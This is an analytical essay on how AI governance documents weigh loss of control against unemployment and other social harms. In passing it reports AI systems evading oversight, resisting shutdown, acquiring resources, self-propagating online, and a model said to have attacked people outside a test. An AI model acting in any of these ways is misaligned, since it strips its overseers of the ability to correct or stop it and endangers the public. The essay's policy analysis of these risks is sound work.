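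The section on loss of control recommends measuring abilities that a system could use to undermine control, such as evading oversight, obtaining money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks, and studying how often and why systems use these abilities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge that assessing loss of control is still "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They define loss of control more broadly than the EU Code does, to include people passively giving up control and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described.

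For downstream impacts, they recommend field tests, forecasts and analysis of how people use AI. Such research can give early warning of problems. In one study they cite, discussions of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum almost six months before mainstream journalists reported on the issue. They call the assessment of societal impacts "greatly under-emphasized in current research", a stronger complaint of neglect than any they make about loss of control in the neighbouring section.

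Labour is still much less prominent than loss of control. It is one of nine topics the document suggests for field tests, along with deepfakes, education and market concentration. A summary for policymakers sorts the priorities into seven areas, including one for loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development, but none for employment. The area called "AI agents in the economy" is about making agents reliable and secure enough for businesses to adopt.

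This is largely because the document covers technical research and excludes policy research. A proposal to study unemployment benefits would not belong in it, however serious unemployment became.

How much research a risk needs is also a separate question from how large the risk is. On sexual abuse images, the document describes the science as "comparatively mature" and says the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and easily removed safeguards. Yet it cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. If governments ranked risks by how much remains to be discovered, they would put some of the best-documented harms near the bottom.

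### How much space each risk gets

One way to compare the prominence of risks in the International AI Safety Report is to count their sections in the chapter on risks. Systemic risks had six sections in the 2025 edition and two in the 2026 edition, while loss of control had one in both. If each section counts equally, systemic risks became less prominent relative to loss of control.

The 2026 edition dropped several topics mainly because its scope was narrower, so the omissions don't show that its writers had come to consider systemic risks less important. The result also depends on which topics are compared. Taken alone, labour markets had one section in each edition, as did loss of control, and the 2026 executive summary covers both topics.

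Counting words would measure length more precisely, but it wouldn't be much better evidence of priority. The writers summarise existing research, so they have more to say about subjects that many people have studied. Passive loss of control, for example, got only one paragraph in 2025. The rules also require writers to explain disagreements and the reasons for them, which can lengthen a section on a risk that many experts consider implausible. If one risk got ten pages because experts dispute it and another got five because they agree it is serious, ranking them by length would wrongly put the disputed risk first.

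### Whether severity explains the priority

Loss of control could deserve priority even if it is improbable, because it could be much worse than unemployment. Based on estimates in the 2025 edition, five million workers losing their jobs might lead to as many as 100,000 additional deaths over 21 years. At that upper figure, a 50% chance of such job losses would mean 50,000 expected deaths. A 0.005% chance of a loss of control that killed a billion people would mean the same number.

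But this argument depends on probability. At a 0.05% chance, the expected deaths from loss of control would be ten times those from unemployment, and at 0.0005% they would be a tenth. An assessment that gives no probability can't establish which of these figures is closer. Some people would also put more weight on extinction than the number of deaths suggests, because it would prevent all future generations from existing.

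The Code contains some evidence that its drafters reasoned this way. The *Safety & Security Chapter* lists features that contribute to a systemic risk, including how quickly harm can occur, whether it can set off chain reactions and how hard it is to reverse. Likelihood is not on the list, though the chapter refers to probability elsewhere. Its preamble also recognises the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. All of this favours including loss of control.

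But severity can't be the whole explanation. A permanent concentration of power would also be very hard to reverse, and the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought it about as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 as AI pursuing its own goals. Yet the Code mentions concentration of power only as an example for companies to consider.

### What developers can test and change

A developer can test whether its model tries to avoid being shut down, and can retrain or withhold the model if it does. The developer can't use such a test to predict how many accountants employers will dismiss, because that depends on what rivals sell, how quickly firms reorganise and what governments do. If one developer withheld a model to protect accountants' jobs, employers might buy a similar one from someone else.

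This best explains why the Code treats loss of control and unemployment differently, since its duties fall on model developers and rely on measures such as testing, filtering data and limiting access. It also fits the Singapore Consensus, which focuses on technical solutions. Both documents could give more attention to loss of control even if everyone involved thought unemployment was the greater danger.

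Developers could still do more about unemployment than the Code requires. They know which tasks people give their models, and sharing this information would help economists find out where AI is replacing workers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite Anthropic's labour market research as an example.

The explanation fails for several other social harms. Developers who can test a model for deception can also test it for racial bias. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors note that most training datasets are closed, so the developer is often the only one who can find and remove illegal images of children. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) links the way developers train and fine-tune their models with risks to fundamental rights.

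### Whether other institutions handle social harms

The third draft of the Code gave another reason for making some risks optional. The drafters considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT examined the laws they named and found gaps in each:

- The Act's rules for AI systems may not cover a product just because it uses an advanced model. Where they do, the product's maker has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce, which may exclude flaws in the model itself.
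- Regulators decide case by case whether the EU's data protection law applies to a particular model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

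CDT makes a good case that these laws leave some people unprotected. A small company that builds a product on a biased model may be unable to fix the bias, while the model's developer, which could fix it, may have no duty to look for it.

None of these laws deals with mass unemployment, but governments have other institutions to handle it, such as employment ministries and benefit systems. The UK also includes automation's effects on jobs in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Few comparable institutions exist for loss of control, and those that do, such as the AI Office and AISI, are a few years old. A new duty to assess loss of control may therefore add more protection than a new duty to assess unemployment.

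That reasoning is sound for a recession or the decline of one industry, but weaker for a permanent fall in demand for labour, which would reduce income tax revenue just as more people needed benefits.

### Critics of the balance

Digital rights groups, among others, thought loss of control was getting too much weight. CDT (2024) objected that the first draft of the Code favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned in its *EU AI Act* response that efforts to reduce better-documented risks would probably get too few resources. Testing whether a model can copy itself leaves engineers less time to test whether it treats job applicants fairly.

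But an unclear likelihood is not necessarily low, and some of the evidence has changed since CDT wrote this in December 2024. AISI found that Mythos 5 had attacked people outside a test, which makes the concern less theoretical.

Others think governments are doing too little about loss of control, even where they list it as a risk. When the EU published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the office. A company's assessment offers little protection if the regulator lacks the expertise to notice its mistakes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report "credible fears" among scientists that AI agents able to earn money and keep themselves running could soon spread online like an invasive species.

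By late 2026, people with both sets of concerns had some influence in Brussels. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. At a November meeting, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research, which the Code treats as a possible source of systemic risk. The forum also elected Lazaro Cabrera as one of its two co-chairs at that meeting.

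Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to relying so heavily on the models themselves. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think developers' safeguards will be enough. The essay announces a new research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have a stake in the subject.

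Their argument exposes a limit of the EU Code. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3–12 months behind the leading closed ones. If every leading company kept a dangerous ability out of its products but other developers released open-weight models that had it, the safeguard might delay public access to it by less than a year. The Singapore Consensus made societal resilience one of the four main parts of its research agenda in July 2026, four months before the essay. Its proposals include repairing vulnerable software faster, sharing reports of serious incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

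Resilience could help with both systemic risk and loss of control. If the five wholesalers kept enough human buyers to run their businesses, they could switch off their AI systems whether the systems were resisting their operators or just making poor decisions. Some of the buyers would keep their jobs too. But a firm that did this alone would be paying for staff its rivals did without, so the wholesalers would probably need a rule that applied to all five.
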